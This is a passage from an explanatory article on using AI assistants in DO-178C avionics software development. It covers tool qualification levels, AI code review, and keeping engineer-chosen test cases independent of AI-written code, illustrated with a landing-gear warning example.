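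A reviewer who checks the generated tests one at a time will find nothing wrong with them, because the fault is a missing test. To verify the output fully, someone has to work out from the requirement which cases are needed and compare that list with the generated tests. Unless the company does this, the test generator needs qualification at TQL-5 under DO-178C's criterion 3.

A specification for the generator, such as "produces a test for every state in the requirement", is easy to write, but it is much harder to show that a language model always meets it.

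An AI tool that replaces a code review cannot meet EASA's condition for use without qualification, however good the tool is. When it finds nothing wrong, someone must review the same code to verify that result, so the tool has not replaced the review.

If the tool replaces only the review, DO-178C's criterion 3 requires no more than TQL-5, even for Level A software. EASA's paper calls for a level "commensurate with the associated risk", which could be read as requiring a stricter level for more critical code. A supplier planning such a tool for Level A software should settle this with the authority early.

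Qualifying an AI review tool seems possible only for a narrow task. A company could specify that the tool must report every sensor read that has no time limit, plant a few hundred such faults in sample code and count how many the tool finds. Nobody can write an equally complete specification for "review this function", since part of a reviewer's job is to notice what the specification omits. The practical option is to add the AI review after the human one, so that its findings don't influence where people look.

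### When AI writes both the code and the tests

The mistake in the landing gear function and the gap in its tests both come from treating "not locked down" as if it meant "up". Two engineers could make this mistake independently, but a single model that writes both the function and its tests is more likely to repeat it. Nogueira and colleagues found shared failures among programs written by one model, which suggests the same thing, though extending their result to a program and its tests is an inference.

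The effect can be large. As an invented example, suppose an assistant writes 1,000 functions and misreads the requirement for 20 of them. An engineer writing the tests might repeat one of those misreadings, so that one fault survives testing, while the same assistant might repeat 12 of them, so that 12 survive. Adding more tests built on the same misreadings does not help, because they will all pass.

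Companies can separate the tests from the code to different degrees.

| Who writes the tests | What the tests may still share with the code |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same session | The prompt, the code and any misreading |
| The same model in a new session, given only the requirement | The model's habits of interpretation |
| Another vendor's model, given only the requirement | Errors common to both models, and ambiguity in the requirement |
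| An engineer, given only the requirement | Ambiguity in the requirement |

Using a new session takes little effort and is worthwhile, because a model that cannot see the code cannot copy expected results from it, but the check is hardly independent. A second vendor's model is better, though it is hard to say how much better, because Tan describes correlated errors between providers. EASA's paper leaves open whether a check by another AI tool could count. Until an authority accepts such a check, a company would be unwise to base its case on one.

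Even the last row is not perfect, because an engineer may well resolve an ambiguous requirement the same way as the assistant. For example, a requirement might refer to "the gear" without saying whether the nose wheel counts. Ambiguous requirements have always been a problem, and they are one reason safety standards require a review of the requirements themselves.

The choice of test cases and the expected results need to be independent, but engineers don't have to type the tests themselves. For many functions, the cases and results fit into a small table. For the gear warning, an engineer could combine heights of 499, 500 and 501 feet with the three gear states. The warning should sound in exactly two of the nine cases, when the height is 499 feet and the gear is either up or moving. Filling in the table takes a few minutes. An assistant can then write the test code, and a simple script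 can confirm that all nine rows appear in it unchanged.

Engineers can also check the tests by altering the code. If the three generated tests still pass after someone replaces `gear == GEAR_UP` with `gear != GEAR_LOCKED`, the tests do not distinguish between the two versions. An engineer must then check the requirement to find out which version is right, and in this case it is the altered one. This method supplements the table of cases but does not replace it, because it depends on choosing an alteration that exposes a gap in the tests.

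Functions like these can be "fully and independently verified" even when AI writes most of the text, provided that people decide what the right answers are. Verification is much harder when no engineer can work out the right answers by hand, as when a navigation function combines readings from several sensors over many minutes. Teams usually compare such a function with a reference program. If the assistant writes both, they may contain the same mistake, which the comparison would miss. So when the assistant writes the function, the reference has to be recorded flight data, an older program already in service, or a model that an engineer has built from the original equations.
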